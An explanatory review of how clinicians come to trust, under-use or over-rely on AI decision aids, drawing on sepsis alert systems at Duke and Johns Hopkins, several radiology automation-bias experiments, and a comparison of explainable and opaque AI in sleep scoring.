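The physician made the final decision in any disagreement because the nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse described deferring to physicians who were not worried about sepsis because they knew the patient, whereas the nurse was "looking at a computer screen". This arrangement protects patients from false alarms, but a physician who rejects a correct alert may meet little resistance.

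Physicians sometimes asked why the system had flagged a patient who did not look septic, and the nurses could not tell them. But the nurses had started reading the patient's chart before phoning, which the designers had not planned, so they could present the patient's symptoms, history and test results. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output does not, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work. The physician heard the nurse's reasons for suspecting sepsis, which may have differed from the reasons for the score. For example, a nurse might mention a cough and a raised lactate when the score depended mainly on something else.

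### What the Duke team credits for the trust

Sendak and colleagues write that "trust in a technology is rooted in relationships". Front-line physicians had proposed the project. Clinicians helped choose the model's inputs and reviewed patient charts to set the threshold for a red card, and two nurses commented on successive versions of the screen. For three months before the launch, the tool ran silently while four clinical experts who had helped design it learned how it behaved so they could train others.

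The team also tested the model on Duke's own patients, presented both its failures and its successes at staff meetings, and summarised its performance and limits for clinicians on a one-page sheet modelled on drug labels. The team registered a clinical trial in advance, discussed turning the system off if the trial missed its targets, and set up an outside board to monitor safety.

These measures justify trust to different degrees. Local test results and a list of known failures help a clinician judge how much to trust the model. A friendly colleague who helped build it makes trust more likely whether or not the model works well.

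Sendak and colleagues report that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early on but "re-calibrated over time". This would be the most direct evidence that trust came to match performance, but they give no figures to support it. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the Duke team's account of the rollout, also presents no data on the tool's clinical impact.

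The interviews suggest that physicians trusted the model less than nurses, who spoke well of its accuracy. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses had also received data on its success, while several physicians were still asking which cases the tool had caught that they had missed. Both groups told Sandhu and colleagues that they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid.

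Some physicians had specific doubts about Sepsis Watch. One knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from the system. Another said that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call came an hour later. If so, the calls partly reflected the physician's own suspicion, as alerts from version 1 of Epic's model appear to have done. The physician had worked this out from experience but could not confirm it. A list on the screen of the inputs behind each score might have settled the matter.

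Physicians who doubted an output still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. They responded to the tool without trusting it, which a questionnaire about trust would not have recorded.

### The same model at Summa Health

In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), who include several of the tool's developers, tested the model at another health system. They used 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

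The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. Even a model that ranks patients this well would therefore produce mostly false alarms.

The model's accuracy carried over to new hospitals, but the study did not measure clinicians' trust. If trust at Duke depended on working relationships with the developers, Summa would have to build its own before its staff trusted the same model. Staff at a hospital with excellent relationships could also come to trust a much worse model.

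### What TREWS shows and how clinicians respond

TREWS shows more than Sepsis Watch. Its alert page, described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), lists the measurements that went into the model, with their values, and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose these, the software replaces each of the patient's values in turn with the population average and recalculates the risk. If a patient's risk falls from 0.70 to 0.40 when her lactate is set to the average, but only to 0.69 when her sodium is, only lactate gets a star. The star doesn't show how large the effect was. The method can also miss an important measurement if another one carries much the same information, because replacing either one alone changes the risk little.

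The page prompts the doctor, or another clinician with authority to order treatment, to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. Another section helps staff order and track treatment.

At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed users, TREWS also raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. The developers added this delay after clinicians' feedback, because doctors wanted to check alerts against what they could see in the patient. The delay reduced early warning somewhat but let doctors verify the alerts, and Henry and colleagues think this probably contributed to trust.

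Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. According to Henry and colleagues, clinicians usually respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from such systems. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

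Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts but confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated. Of every 1,000 alerts, they confirmed about 340 and evaluated but did not confirm about 550. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* attributes the high response rate to clinicians' growing trust in the alerts. The rate shows that they thought the alerts worth answering, or that the page made answering easy, but not that they usually agreed with them.

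The many unconfirmed alerts suggest that clinicians did not accept alerts automatically. It is harder to tell whether they rejected the right ones, because the 38% figure comes from their own judgments. In a separate analysis of patients who did have sepsis, the TREWS team found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert when the case was complex or the presentation atypical. In those cases clinicians relied on the system too little, and a second opinion might have helped those patients most.

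### Fewer deaths after prompt confirmation

The main evidence that TREWS helps patients comes from Adams and colleagues, who monitored about 590,000 patients at the five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk.

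If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about 33 deaths per 1,000 such patients. But the study was observational, so patients were not randomly assigned to a prompt or late response. Doctors can confirm sepsis fastest in patients with textbook signs. Complex and atypical cases, in which doctors more often dismissed the alert, would tend to end up in the group without prompt confirmation, and these patients may be more likely to die whatever the response. Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' presentation and severity, which removes the part of this bias that the records capture, but probably not all of it.

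The study also compared prompt and late responses to TREWS, rather than hospitals with and without it. A prompt response may help patients even if a simpler alert would also have produced it.

Some accounts claim more than this design supports. Suchi Saria, who led the research, said in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022) that "we're seeing lives saved". Medical Xpress notes that several of the study's authors disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company.

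Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine learning alerts measured real-world clinical outcomes. One was a cluster-randomised trial of a different tool in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. An alert can therefore speed up treatment, but the trial did not test whether TREWS saves lives.

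### What TREWS users understood

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the machine learning behind it. The only difference most could name between TREWS and the hospital's previous alert, which followed fixed rules, was that TREWS considered more measurements. Some thought TREWS also just checked whether values had crossed set limits, when it had learned combinations of risk factors from past patients.

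This did not seem to deter them. All 20 preferred TREWS to the old alert, which one physician called "irritating" because it repeatedly prompted for the same test. They did not think knowing the model's reasoning in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to study features such as the stars. They had come to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues and department heads recommend it, and learning how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own.

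The interviewees' misunderstanding could affect patient care. If a patient's values are all slightly abnormal but none has crossed a limit, a nurse who believes that TREWS checks fixed limits might dismiss the alert. A learned model can detect such patterns even when fixed rules miss them. Henry and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who understood the model more accurately made better decisions, so the interviews show only that the clinicians saw no need for a more accurate understanding. The interviewees had also used the system for months and agreed to discuss it, and the researchers included its developers.

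### What clinicians ask for in surveys and interviews

Clinicians asked about AI in general tend to say they want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding AI outputs increases their trust, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Only 22 had ever used AI in their clinical work, so many were predicting how they would react.

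"Understanding" can also mean knowing whether a tool's advice tends to work, as well as how the model reasons. Darla and colleagues showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians, and 7 preferred a fuller version with a link to the study behind the recommendation. Such a study is closer to the validation results that TREWS users valued than to an account of the model's reasoning. The mock-ups differed in several ways at once, so this preference is hard to interpret. In the survey, 79% also thought that over-reliance on AI could harm patients, which is a reason to be wary of explanations that only increase trust.

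Explanations of a model's reasoning seemed to matter to the psychologists at a Danish online clinic whom Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. The psychologists tried out a model that uses a patient's questionnaires to suggest which of four conditions to treat. It showed the evidence for and against each suggestion, and its uncertainty as a violin plot, which is widest at the most likely values. The psychologists said that both features helped them trust the model, partly because the display resembled their own reasoning. They would rely on it only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, and they wanted continuing data on its performance.

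Kelly and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic trust*, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning makes sense, from *extrinsic trust*, which comes from its track record or from tests of its performance. This distinction helps to reconcile the findings, since the Danish display encouraged intrinsic trust, while Duke and Johns Hopkins relied mainly on extrinsic trust. Either kind can be misplaced, because a model can give sensible-looking reasons for a wrong answer, and even one with a good record can be wrong about a particular patient.

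Clinicians may also want explanations more when they disagree with the tool. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians considered explanations essential, particularly when the AI's advice differed from their own judgement. This fits what happened at Duke, where physicians questioned the nurses about patients who did not look septic. It also suggests that how often clinicians want explanations is a poor measure of how useful the explanations are. A doctor may ignore them in 95 cases out of 100 but need them in the other five, when she must decide whether she or the model is wrong.

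In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff who provide HIV care and found that their trust was conditional and developed over time. Participants saw a static mock-up with three example patients, whose displayed risk levels did not come from a running model. They could say whether its explanations seemed useful, but could not test whether the explanations would help them notice an error.

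### Does a clinician need the model's reasons?

Sendak and colleagues defend unexplained scores by comparing them to blood tests, which doctors act on every day without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results. This is a good argument against the view that nobody should use a tool they cannot explain. But the comparison depends on doctors knowing a test's sensitivity and specificity, and on regulators making sure that laboratories are reliable. It therefore supports giving clinicians a tool's error rates instead of its reasoning, but not showing them a score alone. It fits Duke, which tested the model on its own patients, better than it fits a hospital that buys a model and uses it without such testing.

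Error rates and experience can show clinicians how much to trust a system overall, but they do little to show whether a particular alert is right. At Duke, a nurse read the chart and the physician examined the patient to find out which red cards were right. Clinicians at both hospitals could do without an explanation of the model's output partly because they had another way to check it.

That check is weakest when a warning comes early. A patient who will develop sepsis in four hours may have no symptoms yet, and one Duke nurse complained that physicians would not treat patients with stable vital signs, although the alert was meant to catch patients before they became unstable. Nurses also sometimes waited for more information before phoning. TREWS avoided much of this problem by alerting later. If a hospital wants earlier warnings, its doctors will need another reason to act on them. Clinicians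 told Henry and colleagues that evidence from clinical trials might persuade them, as might the experience of dismissing an alert on a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

Clinicians can't reliably judge the alerts from experience, because they often don't find out whether an alert was right. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a call and the patient never develops sepsis, the treatment may have worked or the alert may have been false. Clinicians can also easily overlook cases the system missed, since a yellow card doesn't prompt a call.

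A colleague's recommendation is only as reliable as the information behind it. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues argue that trust forms throughout a tool's development and use, starting long before a clinician sees the screen, citing Sepsis Watch as an example. They also observe that clinicians may trust a tool simply because they value its brand.

Neither Duke nor Johns Hopkins compared its tool with a version that explained more or less, so neither case can show that explanations are unnecessary. The developers of TREWS could test this directly by showing the stars to a random half of clinicians, having independent experts decide which patients had sepsis, and counting how often each group confirmed false alerts and dismissed correct ones.

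## Radiologists who discount AI findings and radiologists who follow wrong ones

Researchers have found that some radiologists dismiss AI findings after barely a glance, while others accept wrong findings that they would probably have caught alone. Both happen even though radiologists can examine the same image that the AI analysed. That should make a wrong finding easier to catch than a wrong sepsis alert, which may come before the patient has any symptoms.

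### Three departments and their unexplained tools

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three radiology departments in a large American teaching hospital for ten months. They watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool that used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before displaying the AI's result. In every department, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion more often than not.

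The chest radiologists looked for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. Their tool circled suspected nodules, many of which the radiologist had not marked. To check a circle, the radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the slices on either side, changed the contrast and looked for the same spot on earlier scans. Scrolling helps them tell nodules from blood vessels because a vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule ends abruptly. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third.

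Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists could not ask the tool questions, so they studied the image again until they could explain the spot in their own terms. They could then judge whether the result was plausible, but they still did not know why the tool had produced it. Being able to judge plausibility was enough to make them want the results. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and set the case aside while she waited.

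The breast radiologists each read more than 100 patients' images a day and spent less than three minutes on each patient. Their tool outlined areas it classified as malignant, but the radiologists had already judged most of these areas normal, and they looked at them briefly and moved on. One described "blowing off" marks on scars and harmless calcium deposits. The radiologists also remained suspicious of some areas that the tool hadn't marked. In one case, a radiologist asked a woman to return for more images because of an unmarked area, which a colleague then judged benign. Taking the AI's result into account might have spared her the second visit, but nobody knew her long-term outcome.

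The paediatric radiologists assessed bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, by matching an X-ray of the hand to a textbook with one reference image for each year of age. Their tool entered an answer such as "11 years 8 months" in the draft report, but they could not tell which bones it had weighted or how it could be so precise. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, saw that the tool had put it closer to 10, checked the X-ray against the textbook again, and kept the original estimate. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. Some of the disagreements may therefore have been over a few months that did not affect the diagnosis, and a display showing only "normal" or "abnormal" would have hidden them.

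An AI research leader at the hospital thought a tool that performs well needs no explanations, much as the Duke team argued about sepsis scores. Good published results did not persuade the breast and paediatric radiologists. But all three tools were equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the chest radiologists regularly used their tool's results. Lebovitz and colleagues point to other differences: the chest radiologists believed their tool found nodules they would miss, the breast radiologists were under extreme time pressure, and a single X-ray of a hand gives a radiologist much less to investigate than a CT scan. Three departments are too few to show which of these mattered most.

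Using the AI took extra time in every department, even on simple cases, though the study gives no figure in minutes. The AI gave a second opinion on every patient, whereas radiologists ask a colleague for one only when they are in doubt. One chest radiologist called the checks "worth the extra time", while a breast radiologist called the AI "just another step for me to do". Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI to speed up the work may press radiologists to skip the checks.

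The study has no patient outcomes, so it cannot show that the breast and paediatric radiologists were wrong to disregard the AI. If most of the AI's marks were false, ignoring them was appropriate reliance, even if the radiologists did it hastily. Measuring appropriate reliance requires a reference answer for each image.

### How much weight radiologists give to a probability

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published as a working paper in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI gave a probability for each of several conditions. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and the patient's clinical history, each independently of the other. The AI did not use the clinical history. Radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and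 said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same patient both with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the first reading.

Before starting, participants saw the AI's output for 50 example patients and information about its accuracy. For the reference answer, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel, which could also be wrong.

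The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they saw the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so the problem was not simply a lack of motivation.

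AI assistance made them about 4% slower, adding roughly seven seconds to a reading of nearly three minutes. That is little time for the kind of checking the chest radiologists did in the field study.

The average effect was small because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure about a case, but made those who had already confidently ruled the condition out less accurate.

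To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 90% becomes 9 to 1. Taking the logarithm of the odds makes it possible to add up separate pieces of evidence:

*final log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading*

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI adds to her own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 50%, and the AI's result favours disease by 9 to 1. She would move to 90% if she gave the AI's result a weight of 1, but only to 64% with a weight of 0.26.

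Such underweighting wastes good advice, but it can't by itself make a reading worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a further mistake, which was treating the AI's result as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray the radiologists had just read. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, that a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the chance is 50%, and that the AI gives 30%. On its own, 30% is well above the usual 10%, so she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate to 59%. But the AI's 30% reflects the same shadow, so she has counted the shadow twice. If only 40% of patients with this pair of readings have the condition, she should have lowered her estimate.

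Radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, on average raising their own estimates when the best use of the evidence would have lowered them. The researchers' model predicted that the AI would help in a quarter of all readings. In those readings, the AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.095, compared with an average error of 0.22. In the other three quarters, it increased their error by 0.03 to 0.04.

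Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, made a similar case in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, he describes radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence". The experiment supports this for radiologists who are new to a tool and get no feedback on their readings. It is weaker evidence about radiologists who have had time to learn how a tool behaves. Even without that time, 48% of the participants improved with the AI.

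### Wrong categories planted in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks, which guides whether the woman needs further tests. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product.

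The supposed AI's suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. For the next 40, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggested categories wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
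| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category, an inexperienced radiologist would typically have rated two or three correctly, and a very experienced one five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

The suggestions probably did not cause all of these errors. As with clinician A's 20 scans in the earlier example, the radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI. The experiment does not show how many, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. But the gap between the two columns is too large for such mistakes to be the main explanation, unless the researchers happened to assign the wrong categories to much harder images.

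Even when the suggested category was correct, radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time. The experiment is best known for demonstrating over-reliance, but it also found under-reliance.

### Cancers that a commercial tool missed

A University of Nottingham study used real mistakes made by a commercial AI. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The tool outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score up to 100, but did not show regions that scored below 10. Cameras tracked where the readers looked.

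The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (10 of 14) without the AI but only 39% with it. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on these images when they had the AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47, which fits with a less thorough search. The result is close to what Karraz and Shahin predicted with "AI Omission Trust", although the researchers did not set out to test that idea.

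False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). Low scores may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did with the AI, which marked three regions with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. When the AI misses a cancer, however, there is no score to warn the reader that the AI's result was uncertain.

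Both changes could also have occurred if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, regardless of what the AI displayed. All the readers worked without the AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

Another eye-tracking study had a more favourable result. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists who read 150 screening mammograms had a 4% higher AUROC with AI than without it, and looked longer at the areas with lesions. Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. The two studies are compatible if readers give more attention to what the AI marks and less to the rest of the image. AI would then help them find the cancers it marks but make them more likely to overlook those it misses.

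Wrong AI advice can change what a doctor recommends without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents (doctors in specialist training), scored the BI-RADS category and the recommended next step separately. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents' accuracy fell significantly on the next step but not on the category. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. In an experiment that recorded only the category, these cases would have looked like resistance to bad advice.

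Seeing an AI's output can also change radiologists' confidence without changing the category they assign. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing the output. When they changed the category, it was often because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. They can make that kind of change without looking at the image again, whereas a change of category can come from a second look.

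### What 45 studies found about wrong advice and prior attitudes

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, most of them with medical images. The review included only studies with at least 30 participants, which excludes the experiments by Dratsch's team and the Nottingham team. It is therefore a separate check on their findings. It does include another analysis of Agarwal's data.

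Clinicians accepted enough wrong advice to perform worse in 9 of 10 studies, though they had some ability to tell it from good advice. In the two studies the review cites on this point, they agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones.

In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes influenced how readily they accepted the AI's recommendations. The studies measured attitudes such as trust in AI, confidence in one's own ability, and whether people accepted advice more readily when they thought it came from a human. None of them tested whether attitudes affected performance. A sceptical radiologist may therefore reject more advice than an enthusiastic one, but the review gives no reason to think that she rejects the incorrect advice in particular.

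Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. Only one followed clinicians over time, and none gave them feedback on how well they were using the AI. The studies therefore mostly cover first encounters and provide little evidence about people like the breast radiologists in the field study, who had formed their low opinion of the tool over several years.

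### Whether experience protects radiologists

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave stronger protection. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% of the same scans without the AI. With the AI, the share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group's percentages are based on only 30 readings.

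Students seem to be at particular risk from wrong AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both overall and among students.

The Nottingham results show the limits of this protection. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team, describes ten readers from the British national breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. If these are the same ten readers, as the matching design suggests, their experience did not prevent a large drop in the number of cancers they found. This may be because experience helps more against a false mark than against a missing one. A radiologist who has seen thousands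 of normal arteries can recognise a marked one as harmless, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark for her to question. No study has yet compared the two kinds of error across levels of experience on the same images.

The broader evidence is mixed. Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger benefit for non-experts, and two found a larger benefit for experts. Experts followed the AI's recommendations less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship. An expert who follows less advice is better protected from the AI's mistakes but gains less when the AI is right and she is wrong.

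In Agarwal's experiment, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from it. How well they know their own accuracy may be a better predictor. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from AI. A radiologist who knows that she often misses small nodules has a reason to carefully check an area the AI has circled, even if she has practised for 20 years.

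### How the same radiologist can make both errors

Under-reliance and over-reliance on AI can occur in the same group of radiologists, so evidence of one doesn't contradict evidence of the other. Dratsch's readers rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions while accepting many of the wrong ones, and Agarwal's gave the AI too little weight and still let it mislead them. In both experiments, radiologists had trouble telling which outputs to follow.

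What the screen displays affects which error is easier to see. A radiologist can adopt a BI-RADS category as it stands, because it is the answer she has to give, but with a probability she has to decide how far to move her own estimate. Suppose she tends to move a third of the way towards whatever the AI displays. On Agarwal's slider, she would appear to discount the AI on every case. In Dratsch's experiment, the same tendency would sometimes move her into the next category, and if the AI's suggestion was wrong, this would count as following it.

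According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. There is little evidence that this works. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities and did no better on average. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested a display of the AI's certainty. In one, clinicians diagnosed better overall with the display, but worse when it showed high certainty. A probability helps a reader decide how much to rely on an output only if it is lower when the AI is wrong and she knows how to combine it with what she has already seen.

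The display only partly explains how radiologists respond to AI findings, because the breast radiologists in the field study saw bare marks and still dismissed them. After years of false marks, they expected the next one to be false too, whereas Dratsch's readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Both groups drew reasonable conclusions from their tool's record but applied them to individual cases where the record was a poor guide.

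Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. Switching makes sense if the unsure clinicians are also the ones who are wrong, and Agarwal's radiologists did benefit from the AI when they were uncertain. The hospital's radiologists had committed to an opinion before seeing the AI's result, which may have made the result easier to dismiss. But having clinicians decide first isn't a proven remedy. The one study in the review that compared the two orders found better performance when the AI's recommendation came first.

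### What artificial error rates do to the findings

Researchers studying wrong AI advice supply far more of it than a good tool would, because they need enough to measure. Dratsch's team made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. The Nottingham team chose 60 cases, and the AI was wrong on 28 of them. In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram categories by one step. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that Dratsch's figures do not apply directly to practice, partly because the tool was simulated.

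The AI's error rate can determine which kind of mistake looks more important. The table applies the accuracy of Dratsch's inexperienced readers to 100 mammograms, first with the experiment's error rate and then with an assumed rate of 5%.

| | 30 of 100 suggestions wrong | 5 of 100 suggestions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is wrong although the suggestion was right | 14 | 19 |
| Reader is wrong and so was the suggestion | 24 | 4 |
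| Reader is correct | 62 | 77 |

Although the radiologists behave in exactly the same way in both columns, most mistakes in the left column involve bad advice, while most in the right involve good advice that the radiologist did not take. Making radiologists more sceptical is the obvious remedy in the left column but would make matters worse in the right. Experience raises overall accuracy by about ten percentage points in the left column and about four in the right.

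Readers would probably behave differently if errors were rarer. They might become less watchful and catch an even smaller share of them. Readers who noticed several odd suggestions among the 40 may have started to check more carefully. If so, the experiment understates the harm each error would do in a clinic.

Planted errors may also fall on different images from real ones. Researchers can attach a wrong category to an easy mammogram, an error that a careful radiologist should catch. A real AI is more likely to err on images that are hard for everybody. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI and the radiologists tended to err in the same direction, and in Nottingham the median reader working alone misjudged 79% of the normal mammograms that the AI had falsely marked. A real AI error is therefore harder to catch than a planted one, but it also causes fewer mistakes, since many radiologists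 would have made the same mistake without the AI.

The lead researcher of the more favourable eye-tracking study, quoted by RSNA, considers the risk of wrong AI information relatively low because several studies have found AI to be as good as radiologists at reading mammograms. Whether a low error rate is reassuring depends on how much the AI helps when it is right. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers respond as they did in Nottingham. They would find about seven of those ten without the AI and about four with it. To make up for the three extra misses, the AI would have to help them find at least three more of the 90 cancers it marks correctly.

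## Sleep recordings and fetal scans: the same AI with and without its reasoning shown

In two studies from 2025, professionals used the same AI with and without its reasoning on the screen. The developers of Sepsis Watch and TREWS never made this comparison. Sleep specialists trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning, but sonographers, who take ultrasound scans, did not. Neither study clearly shows that seeing the reasoning made people more accurate on average, although some sonographers did noticeably better with it and others noticeably worse.

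### Eight sleep scorers and four conditions

An arousal is a brief disturbance of sleep visible in the brain waves. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. To count them, professional scorers go through an overnight recording of brain waves, breathing, pulse and muscle activity, and mark where each arousal starts. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight experienced scorers do this with help from a neural network. The network gives each moment of the recording a confidence score, and the software suggests an arousal where the score passes a threshold.

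The opaque version showed only the suggestions. The transparent version added a curve of the confidence score, with the threshold drawn on it, and a line at the most likely starting point. It also explained each suggestion by showing the ten signals that had influenced it most, with dots on the data points that mattered. A bar chart ranked the signals by importance across all suggestions.

Each scorer worked under four conditions in random order. In two, the AI's suggestions were available from the start, and in the other two, scorers first marked the recording alone and then revised their marks with the AI's help. The table compares their final marks with the hospital's original scoring, the standard on which the researchers had trained the AI. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one score from 0 to 1, which is high only if both are high.

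| When help appeared, and which version | F1, scorers with AI | F1, AI alone | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After manual scoring, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| After manual scoring, opaque | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
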